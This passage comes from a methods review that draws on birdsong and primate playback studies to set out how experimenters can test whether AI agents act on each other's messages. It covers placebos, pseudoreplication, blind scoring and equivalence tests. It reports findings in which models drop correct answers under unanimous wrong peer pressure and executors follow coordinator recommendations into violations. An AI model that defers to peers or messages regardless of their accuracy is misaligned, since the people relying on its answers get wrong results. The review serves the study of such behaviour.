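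Comparing whole games cannot show whether an agent was responding to its partner's latest message, to earlier messages or to its own. The researchers therefore replayed recorded games, changed only the latest message and calculated the model's probability of choosing A. If that probability is *p* in one round and *q* in the next, the expected rate of switching is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

Their placebo consisted of irrelevant facts, such as that the sky is blue, presented as the partner's message. The first two columns of figures give the percentage-point reduction in expected switching compared with no message. Negative figures mean more switching.

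| Model | Placebo | Real message | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −8.19 | 12.94 | 21.12 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | −10.92 | −0.75 | 10.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −6.38 | −0.43 | 5.95 |
| Falcon 3 7B | −0.52 | 4.40 | 4.93 |

The placebo made all four models switch more, so the presence of a message and its content have opposite effects, as Zhang and Emu found in some of their tests of latent messages. In Granite the two effects almost cancel out. Yet Granite switched 73.5 points less in whole games with messages than in games without them. The latest message cannot explain that difference, so it must come from earlier messages, the moves they led to or what the agent itself had written.

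In a second experiment, the researchers standardised the partner's message to either "I intend to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome this round" or a stated intention to prioritise its own score. They paired each message with a record in which the partner had just played A or B. After A, the selfish message raised Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 points compared with the cooperative one. After B, it lowered it by 24.3 points. Granite showed the same reversal, Falcon responded strongly only after A, and Qwen responded weakly in both cases. A message's effect on these models therefore depends on what the partner has just done, similar to how monkeys weigh a call against its setting.

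The measure can miss a message's effect because it ignores which action the agent settles on. Suppose an agent always played A after the cooperative message and B after the selfish one. Its expected switching would be zero with either message, so the comparison would show no effect even though the message had determined every move. Causal influence of communication, which compares the action probabilities, would detect the effect.

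### Removing part of the receiver's internal response

Lorè and colleagues also looked for the effect of these messages inside Qwen and Falcon. Both models process text through 28 layers, each producing a long list of numbers. At a given layer, the researchers averaged these lists separately over many prompts with the cooperative message and many with the selfish one. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction *d*. In each set of prompts, the partner had just played A as often as B, so the partner's last move could not create the difference.

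They then had the models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with messages, while removing this component whenever an agent chose an action. If *h* is the list of numbers at that layer, they replaced it with

*h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

This removes only the part of *h* that lies along *d*. Removal had no significant disruptive effect at any tested layer up to layer 18. At layer 22, it raised Qwen's switching from 6% to 70%. Falcon's switching rose most at layer 20, by 58 percentage points. Qwen still made each choice with high confidence, but it went back to alternating.

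The experiment shows that steady play depends on something in these late layers, but it is weaker evidence that this is the models' response to the message. The researchers did not repeat the removal with random directions, so other changes to the same layers might be equally disruptive. The two messages also favour different actions, so the direction may simply represent a leaning towards A or B. Removing it could then disturb the choice of action regardless of what led to it. A better test would apply the same removal in games without messages and see whether it did less damage.

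### What counts as a neutral message

These studies use different placebos, which can answer different questions. Zhu tried several neutral vocabularies and found the same 18.8-point difference from the real message each time, which suggests that the result does not depend on one oddly worded placebo. Gong and colleagues' "N/A" is somewhere between silence and a placebo, because it keeps the heading for a teammate's answer but provides none. Their main experiment has no second control, so it cannot separate the effect of a message's presence from the effect of its content, although the reversed messages provide independent evidence that content has an effect.

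Irrelevant facts are a poor placebo if they look strange coming from a partner. When Lorè and colleagues gave Qwen such facts as if they came from its partner, expected switching rose by 8.19 points, but it fell by 7.39 when the same sentences were presented as unrelated text. The rise may have occurred because a remark about the sky is odd coming from a partner. A dull but ordinary message, closer to the contact calls that ethologists use, might have had less effect.

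Even a message with no relevant content can produce improvements that look like evidence of communication. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a message must have added knowledge if a receiver gets some questions right only with it and others only without it. In place of the real message, receivers, mostly small Qwen models, got either a message written for another question or the original question with its answer options reordered. Both substitutes changed some answers, in some cases for the better. The paper then calculated how many questions a perfect judge could get right by choosing the best available answer to each. With the rate of answer changes matched, these substitutes reproduced a median of 76% of the gain that real messages offered. Evaluators therefore need to count the answers a message makes wrong as well as those it corrects.

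### How much reliance is too much

A receiver should change its mind when the sender is right and hold firm when the sender is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, measured both. They saved agents' independent answers, paired an agent that was right with one that was wrong, and let one see the other's message before answering again. For Qwen3-4B on medical exam questions, with 116 cases behind each percentage, the results were:

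| What the receiver saw | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| Sender's answer | 38.8% | 80.2% |
| Sender's answer and reasoning | 80.2% | 42.2% |
| The same, with instructions to verify each claim | 56.9% | 67.2% |

A receiver that always copied the sender would score 100% and 0%, and one that never changed its answer would score 0% and 100%, so both would average 50%. The actual receiver averaged between 59% and 62% in the three conditions with a message, only modestly better than either policy. Adding the reasoning made it much more likely to follow the sender but hardly better at judging when to do so, and the verification instructions removed most of that increase in compliance.

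These figures also complicate the claim in the title of Qu and colleagues' paper. In their experiment, peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer raised the share of right answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 62.9%, while peers who unanimously gave the right answer raised the share of wrong answers that models corrected only from 32.7% to 51.5%. But the peers gave no reasons, and questions that a model first gets wrong are likely to be harder. When the sender explained its reasoning to Qwen3-4B, the model changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

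Zhu's safeguards had a similar trade-off. Telling executors to treat recommendations as evidence without authority cut violations by 9.4 points but also cut benign successes by 17.7 points. Telling them to check the requirements before acting cut both by 8.9 points.

Filtering out bad messages works only if the filter is accurate enough. For gpt-4o-mini on BIRD, Gong and colleagues found that removing a wrong message raised accuracy by 10.9 points, while removing a right one lowered it by 20.7. If a share *p* of the removed messages are wrong, the filter breaks even when

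10.9*p* = 20.7(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≈ 66%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where senders were usually right and removing wrong messages helped little, the break-even point is about 94%. The detector they tried was right about 92% of the messages it flagged on BIRD, but only 35% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The same filter would therefore help one team and harm another.

In the experiments by Zhu and by Gong and colleagues, receivers benefited most from messages when they lacked information, but relied too much on some messages when they already had a safe option or good evidence. The cheap-talk experiments cannot show whether agents relied too much on messages, because they mainly measure how steadily the agents played, and steady play can be good or bad.

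The three studies tested models that differ too much to give a single estimate of how readily language models follow one another. Lorè and colleagues used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Gong and colleagues' receivers ranged from gpt-4o-mini to gpt-5.4, and Zhu's models included Claude Sonnet 5. None of the studies tested the most capable models available by late 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best record in Zhu's tests, but it received only its own coordinator's advice, which never recommended skipping the check.

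## Independent samples, blind scoring and absent responses

A program can run the same executor a thousand times overnight, so experiments with AI agents can look far larger than any field study of monkeys. But the strength of their evidence depends on how many different messages, tasks and models they use. Ornithologists argued about the same problem for more than twenty years, because many birdsong studies had tested many birds with very few recordings.

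### One song from each dialect

*Design of Song Playback Experiments*, a 1986 paper by the zoologist Donald Kroodsma, describes a deliberately flawed experiment that combines the designs of several papers then recent. Blue-winged warblers sing two types of song, one much the same everywhere and the other varying by local dialect. The experiment tests whether males in Amherst, Massachusetts, can tell their own songs from those of Millbrook, New York. The experimenter records one song of each type in each place, plays the Amherst and Millbrook versions alternately from two loudspeakers 20 metres apart, and notes where the male goes. After 20 playbacks to 10 birds, the males respond differently to the two versions of the variable song (p = 0.05) but not to the two versions of the other (p = 0.50). The experimenter concludes that warblers recognise dialects in only one type of song.

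The experiment does not support this conclusion, because it tested only one recording of the variable song from each dialect. The Millbrook recording may be shorter or have background noise, and the males may be responding to that. Playing the same two recordings to another hundred males would show more precisely how Amherst birds respond to them, but not how they respond to other Millbrook songs. Familiarity is also a problem, because one of the 10 males hears his own song and several hear a neighbour's.

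Kroodsma recommends a different recording for every playback, or at least four or five for 20 playbacks. The Amboseli vervet trials came close, using nearly every recording only once. If males in Amherst respond more strongly to an Amherst song than to a Millbrook song, the experimenter should also play both songs in Millbrook. If males there also respond more strongly to the Amherst song, that song is simply more provoking. Playing songs twice to each of 10 birds gives a sample of 10, not 20.

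*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) had already named this kind of error. Researchers commit pseudoreplication when they test for a treatment's effect as if they had independent repetitions of the treatment when they do not. Hurlbert found it in 27% of 176 ecological experiments.

### The dispute over pseudoreplication

Kroodsma developed the argument in 1989, and Clive Catchpole and William Searcy debated with him how serious the problem was. All three then joined 14 other researchers in writing a consensus statement (McGregor, Catchpole and colleagues, 1992), published in *Design of Playback Experiments*. They defined pseudoreplication as using a sample size that does not suit the hypothesis, and agreed that researchers should avoid it.

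Under this definition, the same data can support one claim but not another. Searcy, Nowicki and Hughes (1997), in *The Response of Male and Female Song Sparrows to Geographic Variation*, played Pennsylvania sparrows many different songs from their own area and from one site in New York. They could conclude that these birds respond more strongly to local songs than to songs from that site. To make the same claim about foreign songs in general, they would have needed songs from many sites, with the number of sites as their sample size.

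Practice changed slowly. *Pseudoreplication in playback experiments, revisited a decade later* (Kroodsma, Byers and colleagues, 2001) surveyed playback studies of land animals, and Deecke reports that 75% of those studies had not truly replicated their treatments. Deecke's own count for marine mammals was 25 of 42 studies, or 60%. Most of the other 17 avoided the problem because of their subject. Eight concerned recognition of individuals or kin, where each recording suits only one listener, and seven tested responses to human-made noise, mostly using the actual source. Only two studies on other subjects avoided it. Deecke does not dismiss the 25 pseudoreplicated studies, because using too few recordings misleads only if those recordings are unusual, but readers can rarely tell whether they are.

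Later evidence suggests that using too few recordings makes single studies unreliable without invalidating a whole literature. *Subspecies status and methods explain strength of response to local versus foreign song* (Parker, Greig and colleagues, 2018) pooled 57 studies of songbirds. Results varied more among experiments with at most one recording for every four trials, but less severe shortages of recordings had no such effect. On average, birds responded more aggressively to local song than to foreign song, however the researchers counted the sample.

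Too few recordings can also hide a real effect. In 1985 Searcy and others played four local and four foreign songs to female sparrows. The females courted 1.36 times as much in response to the local songs, but the difference was not significant. In two later experiments with new recordings, Searcy and colleagues found ratios of 4.81 and 4.75. In the second, they played each of nine pairs of tapes to two females and treated each tape's average as one observation. The researchers had no satisfactory explanation for the contrast with the 1985 result. An unlucky choice of songs in 1985 might explain it, but they thought that unlikely with four songs of each kind.

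Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem* (2009), argued that the idea of pseudoreplication rests on a misunderstanding of statistical independence, and that no universal rule can decide which experiments are acceptable. In a later reply to critics, they gave the example of measuring fish in a pond. They considered the measurements independent because measuring one fish doesn't help predict the size of the next. Coss, in *Pseudoreplication conventions are testable hypotheses* (2009), agreed that researchers should test such rules before enforcing them.

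Hurlbert (2010) answered in *Pseudoreplication capstone* that independence depends on the question. Suppose a researcher takes several samples of insects from each of two plots, one of them treated with herbicide. The samples are independent evidence about whether the plots differ, but not about whether herbicide matters, because the plots might have differed anyway. Hurlbert also rejected the claim that averaging the samples within each plot wastes statistical power. In a simple experiment of this kind, a full analysis of every sample gives the same p-value for the treatment as an analysis of the averages.

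Hurlbert is more convincing on the central point, because sampling more insects from one treated plot can't replace treating a second plot. But Schank and Koehnle are right that a rigid rule would reject useful work. For example, an auditor who wants to know why an executor obeyed one particular message can validly run that message a thousand times, as long as the conclusion is limited to that message.

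### How much evidence is in a thousand runs

Most tests of agents are meant to support a broader claim, for example that executors follow coordinators' recommendations. Suppose an experimenter writes 20 recommendations and runs the executor 50 times with each. Some recommendations are more persuasive than others, so runs with the same message tend to turn out alike. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this likeness. It is zero if all the messages are equally persuasive, and one if each message always produces the same result. For *k* messages with *m* runs each,

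effective sample size = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 64. With an average payment rate of 50%, a ρ of 0.3 means the rates for individual messages have a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. An experimenter who treated all 1,000 runs as independent would report a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points, when the true margin is about 12.

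More runs hardly help:

| Messages | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 66 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 91 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If ρ is 0.3, 20 messages can provide at most 20/0.3, or about 67, effective observations, however many times the experimenter runs them. A total of 200 runs spread over 40 messages provides more effective observations than 10,000 runs spread over 20. The value of 0.3 is only an assumption, and the experimenter should estimate ρ from a pilot study. If ρ were 0.05, the original 1,000 runs would provide about 290 effective observations.

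Language models usually choose each word partly at random, but an experimenter can reduce this randomness until repeated decoding, or running a model several times on the same text, gives nearly identical results. The correlation between runs of the same message is then close to one, so 1,000 runs of 20 messages provide about as much information as 20 independent samples.

### Analysing repeated runs

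The simplest remedy, which Deecke recommends for recordings, is to average all the responses to each exemplar and use the number of exemplars as the sample size. If every task has both a real message and a placebo, the experimenter can calculate one difference per task and analyse those differences. Pairing also removes variation that affects both conditions equally, such as an executor's general readiness to pay in a particular task.

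A random-effects model keeps the individual runs but estimates how much tasks and messages vary. For an executor that either pays or does not, it might be

log-odds of paying = *a* + *b*x + *u* + *v*x + *w*

Here x is 1 for a real message and 0 for a placebo, and *b* is the average content effect on the log-odds scale. For each task, *u* is how readily the executor pays after a placebo, and *v* is how far the content effect differs from the average. The effect of the particular wording is *w*. Leaving out *v* would assume the real message has the same effect in every task, which would usually make the result look too certain.

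Resampling needs fewer assumptions about the shape of this variation. A computer draws tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size. It keeps all of each task's messages and runs, recalculates the content effect, and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the effect. If the same messages appear in several tasks, the computer has to draw messages and tasks separately. With very few tasks, such as the dozen in Zhu's test of necessary messages, the interval is likely to be too narrow. Neither method can show how executors would respond to kinds of message the experimenter never tried.

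### Messages and receivers that are too much alike

Two hundred messages from the same prompt template may be little better than a single sample. If every recommendation reads "Per policy, please settle invoice __ today", the executor may be responding to "per policy", and the experimenter cannot detect this by changing only the invoice number. The messages need different structures and should preferably come from several writers or models. Editing a single detail makes two versions of a message easier to compare, but it does not make the pair representative. McGregor likewise notes that an animation of one crab waving is still only one example of waving.

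Putting many messages into one history does not solve the problem either. Deecke notes that some researchers combined several songs into one tape and played it to every bird, but one abnormal song could have caused the whole response. Likewise, a conversation with 10 warnings is one exemplar if every executor reads it.

Receivers also need replication. Ten executors with different names and roles but the same underlying model are closer to one bird tested 10 times than to 10 birds. They are enough for a claim about that model, but a claim about language models in general requires several models. Versions of the same model, or models that learned from each other's output, may not count as fully independent samples.

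Two other faults in Kroodsma's imaginary experiment are easy to repeat with software. The experimenter tested warblers with one type of song in May and the other mainly later, when the birds may have lost interest. A company can change a model between batches of runs, so experimenters should interleave the conditions. The experimenter also kept testing until the result became significant. Checking for significance at five equally spaced points, and stopping at the first success, raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

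### Scoring without knowing the condition

In Kroodsma's example, the person who called out each bird's position had also thought of the hypothesis and made the tapes. That person knows which result would be most exciting, and may unintentionally judge an ambiguous position in favor of that result. Kroodsma's solution is to give the job to an assistant who does not know the hypothesis. If people cannot hear the difference between the songs, the assistant can instead conceal from the observer which one is playing.

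The official findings about Marc Hauser, a former Harvard psychologist, show how much can depend on scoring. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees investigations of misconduct in federally funded health research, published them in the Federal Register as *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2012). Hauser neither admitted nor denied misconduct, and the settlement was not an admission of liability.

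In a 2002 paper by Hauser and two colleagues, cotton-top tamarins heard a pattern of syllables, such as AAB, until they habituated to it. A graph showed how 14 monkeys then responded to either the same pattern or a different one, such as ABB. ORI found that the monkeys never heard the same pattern after habituation, so half the data in the graph was fabricated. Blind scoring would not have helped, because there were no responses in that condition to score. Hauser retracted the paper in 2010. According to the retraction notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Monkey business?* (2010), the paper was retracted because an internal Harvard examination found that the data did not support the reported findings, and Hauser accepted responsibility for the error.

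Other ORI findings do concern scoring. In an unpublished playback experiment with rhesus monkeys, a research assistant first coded the responses, and the assistant and Hauser agreed that the procedure had been incorrect. Hauser then recoded the 201 trials and changed 36 of the codes, 29 of them in the direction the hypothesis predicted, and the result became significant (p < 0.01). ORI found that Hauser had falsely changed the coding. According to the Federal Register, Hauser later acknowledged to collaborators that the coding was incorrect and that the study did not support the hypothesis.

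ORI also found that early versions of a manuscript about tamarins falsely described two blind observers, when Hauser alone had coded one of the experiments. A revised version gave figures for agreement between observers, although one experiment had only one. Hauser and his collaborators corrected these problems before publication in 2007.

In the rhesus experiment, coding 18% of the trials differently was enough to produce a significant result. An honest scorer with a slight bias could have a similar effect if many responses were ambiguous. Experimenters can guard against this by keeping the original recordings and having a second person, who does not know the conditions, score at least some of them independently.

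With agents, a program like Zhu's can score actions without access to the message the executor received. Vaguer questions, such as whether the executor took a warning seriously, require judgement. Experimenters often use a model judge for these, a language model that scores the transcript. The transcript normally includes the message, which reveals the condition to the judge. The judge may then rate the same behaviour as cautious after a warning but not after a placebo.

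The experimenter can remove the message and ask the judge about specific actions, such as which records the executor opened before paying. A program can then compare the answers with the message. The executor may still reveal the condition by writing something like "as the coordinator warned", so the experimenter should also ask the judge to guess the condition. If the judge guesses better than chance, the blinding has failed.

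An experimenter can also run a playback experiment on the judge by replacing the warning in each transcript with a placebo and leaving the executor's behaviour the same. If the judge rates 40% of executors as cautious with the warning but only 25% with the placebo, the 15-point difference comes entirely from the judge. Errors that do not depend on the condition do less harm. If the judge gets 10% of all cases wrong, whatever the true answer, a real difference of 45 points will shrink to 36, but no difference will appear where none exists.

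### Free-ranging dogs that seemed not to tell barks apart

Playback results can be wrong because biased scoring produced a false effect or because the experiment was too weak to detect a real one. *Free-ranging dogs do not distinguish between barks without context* (Manna and Bhadra, 2020) describes tests on 157 dogs in 40 groups in West Bengal, India. The researchers hid a loudspeaker about three metres from the centre of each group and played barks from that group and two others. They repeated each recording three times, in separate sessions.

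The design avoids the main problem Kroodsma raised, because every group had its own recording and heard recordings of different groups. But dogs in the same group can see and hear one another react, so 40 is a safer sample size than 157.

The dogs responded about as often to their own group's barks as to others' (p = 0.796). The researchers also found no significant difference in how quickly, how long or in what way the dogs responded. Manna and Bhadra conclude that the dogs could not tell the barks apart without other cues. The p-value does not establish this, because results that would be unsurprising if there were no difference might be just as unsurprising if there were a moderate one.

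The dogs' most common response was a change of state, mainly becoming alert. A dog might become alert at a stranger's bark because it recognised it as a stranger's, and at its own group's bark because it came from an empty bush. McGregor warns that two signals may call for the same response even when the animal can tell them apart. Free-ranging dogs respond to other groups' barks in territorial exchanges, which gives some reason to suspect that happened here, though in those exchanges they may have sights and smells to guide them.

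Manna and Bhadra also measured six acoustic features of the barks and found that the groups overlapped almost completely, which makes their conclusion more plausible. However, dogs may use other features, and Manna and Bhadra cite earlier work in which pet dogs distinguished barks from different individuals.

The wrong measure can hide a strong response. When Deecke and colleagues played killer whale sounds to harbour seals, fewer seals remained visible at the surface, but the distance between the loudspeaker and the nearest seal did not change consistently. The seals had probably dived and headed for shallow water or kelp, which could lie in any direction. If the researchers had measured only distance, they might have concluded that the seals ignored the sounds.

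A response may also come too late for the experimenter to notice. Manna and Bhadra waited two minutes between recordings and watched each group for 30 minutes after each set of three, so they could not have linked a delayed response to a particular recording. An executor might pay an invoice despite a warning about the supplier, then refuse the supplier's next invoice. The experimenter should observe the run until it ends and, if the agent keeps notes between tasks, continue into the next task.

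A positive control, a signal that should produce a response if the method works, makes a null result easier to interpret. Deecke describes a test of whether dolphins listen for fish. The researchers also played dolphin whistles because they knew dolphins turn towards those sounds. If the dolphins had ignored the whistles too, the researchers would have suspected the equipment or the measure. The dog study had no such control and mentions no blinding. The experimenter who played the recordings also coded the videos.

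### Testing for no meaningful effect

An equivalence test can provide evidence that an effect is too small to matter. The experimenter first chooses a margin, such as 5 percentage points, and then tests separately whether the data rule out an effect of −5 points or lower and an effect of +5 points or higher. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5.

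Suppose the executor pays in 51% of runs with the coordinator's message and 50% with a placebo. With 1,000 independent runs in each condition, the 90% interval for the difference is −2.7 to 4.7 points, so the experimenter can report that the message has no meaningful effect. If each condition instead has 20 messages with 50 runs each, and ρ is 0.3, the interval is −13.6 to 15.6 points. Neither difference would be significant in an ordinary significance test, but only the first result is evidence that the message hardly matters.

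With a margin of 5 points, the possible conclusions are:

| 90% interval for the effect | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2.7 to 4.7 | No meaningful effect |
| 1 to 4 | An effect, but too small to matter |
| −13.6 to 15.6 | Inconclusive |
| 8 to 20 | An effect large enough to matter |

Such tests need many exemplars. If the executor pays half the time and the message truly has no effect, the experimenter needs about 1,700 effective observations per condition for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within 5 points. With ρ at 0.3, this requires at least 514 different messages per condition, however often the experimenter runs each one. Pairing each real message with a matched placebo can greatly reduce that number. If the measured differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 80 pairs are enough.

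The experimenter should choose the margin before seeing the results and base it on the consequences of being wrong. A margin of five points might be acceptable for the order in which an executor pays invoices, but not for how often it pays without approval. Researchers should also publish null results in full. Parker and colleagues found larger average effects in studies that reported only some of their results in enough detail to use, probably because researchers tend to leave out the details of weak results.

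Manna and Bhadra did not run an equivalence test. As a rough guide to what one could have shown, suppose each of the 40 groups heard one playback of its own barks and one of another group's, and had an even chance of responding to each. Even if the response rates were identical, the 90% interval for the difference between them would be about ±18 percentage points. The real experiment had three playbacks of each group's own barks and six of other groups'. If a group's responses to successive playbacks were unrelated, the extra playbacks would narrow the interval to about ±9 points. That would be enough to rule out a large difference in how often the dogs responded, but not a small one.

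A more precise result would still apply only to the measure used. If an executor is warned of a duplicate, checks the earlier invoice and then pays anyway, its payments could pass an equivalence test even though it acted on the warning.

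## What a response does not reveal about the signal

When a vervet hears a recorded leopard alarm and runs up a tree, something in the call has affected it, but the run does not show what the call meant. Arnold and Bar-On (2020), in *Primate Pragmatics, Expressive Behavior and the Evolution of Language*, list three possibilities that even careful field experiments can hardly tell apart. The call might mean "leopard", indicate that the caller wants others to climb, or express a kind of arousal that vervets feel mainly around leopards. A listener has reason to climb in all three cases.

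Researchers can also give a call the wrong label. Domestic chickens hunch down at one alarm call and fly up to perches at another, so researchers thought the first was for eagles and the second for foxes. But when chickens saw videos of foxes on overhead screens and eagles on the ground, they gave the "eagle" call to the foxes and the "fox" call to the eagles (recounted in Cartmill, 2023, *Overcoming bias in the comparison of human language and animal communication*). The calls evidently indicated where an attack would come from, whatever the attacker. Playing the calls to other chickens could not have shown this, because hunching down is a suitable response to any danger from above, including an eagle.

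### Functional reference

Fichtel (2020) credits Peter Marler, Joseph Macedonia and Christopher Evans with the term "functionally referential" for such calls. The word "functionally" limits the claim to how the animals behave and leaves open what goes on in their minds. Marler and colleagues wrote in 1992 that the idea "remains neutral about the underlying mental processes" (quoted in Wheeler and Fischer, 2012, *Functionally referential signals*).

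*Contextually variable signals can be functionally referential* (Scarantino and Clay, 2014) restates two criteria that Macedonia and Evans set out in 1993. The production criterion requires that a particular class of events reliably prompts the call and that little else does. The class can be as broad as raptors or as narrow as African crowned eagles. The perception criterion requires that listeners can choose a fitting response from the call alone, with no predator or other cue present.

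The production criterion is a strict form of positive signalling, and the perception criterion requires a content effect that also suits the event. Playback tests only the perception criterion. To test the production criterion, researchers need to know every situation in which animals give the call. Arnold and Bar-On point out that most studies showed animals predators or played calls to them, which could not reveal whether the animals also gave the calls at other times.

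Many alarm calls fail the production criterion. Several species also give their ground-predator alarm in response to falling trees, harmless animals or members of their own group. Fork-tailed drongos, an African bird species, imitate the alarms of meerkats and pied babblers to scare them away from food, then steal it.

Scarantino and Clay explain why listeners may still do well to respond. Suppose taking cover costs *c* in lost feeding time, and staying in the open when an eagle attacks costs *L*. If cover gives complete protection, a listener should take it whenever

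*p* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*

where *p* is the probability of an eagle given the call. If an attack costs 100 times as much as an interrupted meal, the threshold is 1%. By that standard, even the eagle-like calls in Price and colleagues' sample, of which 39% came from encounters with eagles, would easily justify taking cover. A strong response is therefore poor evidence that a signal is reliable. An executor that stops at every fraud warning may be behaving sensibly even if most of the warnings are false.

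### Influence or information

Michael Owren and Drew Rendall doubt that listeners need to extract any information from calls. In their affect-conditioning model, as Wheeler and Fischer summarise it, a young vervet hears an eagle alarm, and the jarring sound startles it. Moments later it sees an eagle, which frightens it. After enough such experiences, the call alone frightens the monkey and makes it flee, without it needing to think of an eagle.

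Some evidence fits this account. Infant squirrel monkeys raised in isolation startled at recorded alarm calls and avoided them, but explored the source of other unfamiliar sounds. Infant vervets also startle at every alarm and learn the specific escape for each one over several months. But a monkey learning what each call indicates might develop the same way.

In *Redefining animal signaling*, Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010) define signalling as influence on the perceiver. They complain that researchers describe calls as "encoding" information without defining either term. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, information is only a statistical relation between events, but biologists often write as if a call contained a message for the listener to decode.

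Male túngara frogs, for example, call with a "whine" and sometimes add a "chuck". Adding the chuck attracts more females, even in related species whose males never produce it. Its strongest frequencies match those that one of the female's inner-ear organs is most sensitive to. Males seem to have exploited a sensitivity that existed before the chuck did, so the females' preference did not evolve as a way of decoding it.

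In *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication*, Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues (2010) reply that listeners evolve too. If responding to a signal brought listeners no benefit on average, natural selection would favour those that ignored it. The paper also cites responses that sound alone cannot explain. Chickens respond very differently to food calls and ground-predator alarms, although the two sound similar, and they respond differently to the same food call if they already know about the food. Birds and primates that overhear a contest respond according to which caller dominated the other.

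These examples are strong evidence against the idea that a call's sound acts on the nervous system in a fixed way, but weaker evidence against conditioning, because a conditioned response can also depend on the setting. Wheeler and Fischer accept this but note that conditioning becomes a cumbersome explanation as the settings multiply, and that some settings are too rare for an animal to have learned a separate response to each. They favour the informational view but acknowledge that no experiment had decisively separated the two.

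The views are also closer than the argument makes them seem. Seyfarth and Cheney themselves describe what a listener learns in terms of conditioning. An alarm is informative to the extent that an eagle is more likely when the call occurs than when it does not. The main remaining disagreement is whether the call makes the listener mentally represent an eagle. Replacing messages between AI agents measures the messages' influence directly, but it doesn't show whether a message makes the receiving agent represent what the message is about.

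### Making room for context

Wheeler and Fischer concluded in 2012 that the concept of functional reference was no longer useful. Researchers had valued functionally referential calls as a possible link to human language, but a call that always indicates an eagle may be easier to interpret than one whose cause the listener has to work out from the situation. Wheeler and Fischer recommended plainer terms, such as "predator-specific alarm calls".

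Scarantino and Clay would keep the term but apply it to a signal together with its context. They say that a signal X in context C refers to an event Y if X correlates with Y in C, and if presenting X in C without Y reliably produces responses suited to Y. Context matters for Diana monkeys, for example, which usually respond to the alarm calls of guinea fowl as if a leopard were near. But if they have already had signs of humans nearby, they respond as if the birds had seen people.

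Correlation alone is not enough to determine what a call refers to. A vervet's snake alarm correlates with snakes, but it also correlates with the caller's fear, probably more strongly. On Scarantino and Clay's account, the alarm refers to snakes because listeners respond to it in ways appropriate to snakes. Most of the Samara vervets merely looked towards the loudspeaker, which does not count as such a response.

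Wheeler and Fischer (2015), in *The blurred boundaries of functional reference*, object that almost any signal will correlate with something if researchers divide contexts finely enough. They also argue that the male túngara frog's call meets both new criteria. The call predicts the presence of a mate, and the female responds as if to one, yet her response may be purely hormonal. A fitting response is therefore necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a receiver attributes meaning to a signal.

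Experimenters can largely answer the first objection by specifying the contexts and the fitting responses before the test. The second is harder to answer because a claim about meaning concerns how a receiver comes to respond as it does, and the criteria describe only its behavior.

### Signals that produce no immediate response

Cartmill also objects that playback works best for sounds, especially alarms, that make animals do something visible at once. It is poor at detecting signals that have delayed effects or change only an animal's internal state. Cartmill points out that the article itself would count as meaningless by this standard unless its readers reacted visibly and at once.

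This bias affects which signals researchers consider meaningful, but it does not undermine the positive results for alarm calls. Physiological measures can reveal some of the hidden responses. Wheeler and Fischer cite an experiment in which Belding's ground squirrels heard recordings of two alarm calls, one associated with land predators and the other with aerial ones. The two calls affected their heart rate and stress hormones differently.

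A receiver may also understand a signal but have no reason to act. In one playback experiment, male baboons responded strongly to the screams of a female they had a close relationship with, especially when the recording included threats from a male that might kill her infant. Other males mostly ignored the screams. Wheeler and Fischer suggest that these males may have drawn the same conclusion about the danger but cared less, since the infant was unlikely to be theirs. Scarantino and Clay reply that we cannot tell from the data whether these males drew that conclusion.

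With software agents, the experimenter can change whether a signal matters to the task. Suppose an executor is archiving old invoices when it receives a warning about a supplier's bank account, and it carries on archiving. The experimenter can restart it with the same warning in its history and ask it to pay that supplier. The experimenter can also ask a separate copy about the account directly, without disturbing the original run. A correct answer would show only that the executor had access to the warning's content, which may not have affected its actions.

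### Three readings of a warning

A similar ambiguity to that of the leopard call arises when a coordinator writes, "The bank account on invoice 7 doesn't match our records," and the executor holds the payment. If it would have paid after a placebo, there is a content effect. But the executor may have used the fact about the account, treated the message as an order not to pay invoice 7, or become more cautious about everything. Testing it on other invoices can separate these readings:

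| How the executor treats the warning | Invoice 7 | Invoice 9, same supplier and account | Invoice 12, another supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a fact about the account | Hold | Hold | Pay |
| As an order not to pay invoice 7 | Hold | Pay | Pay |
| As a general alarm | Hold | Hold | Hold |

An experimenter who looked only at invoice 7 would measure the same effect in every row. Even the full table doesn't rule out an executor that simply distrusted the supplier, since it would also hold invoices 7 and 9 and pay invoice 12. The experimenter can test for this by adding an invoice from the same supplier with the usual account number, much as the videos of overhead foxes separated the kind of predator from its position. The experimenter can also add a record that the supplier has confirmed the new account by telephone. An executor that uses the fact and understands why it matters should then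 pay invoice 7.

Passing all these tests would be good evidence that the executor uses the warning roughly as a person would. It would not settle whether the executor understands the warning in any richer sense, such as consciously, but an audit does not need to settle that.

### Reading too much or too little into behaviour

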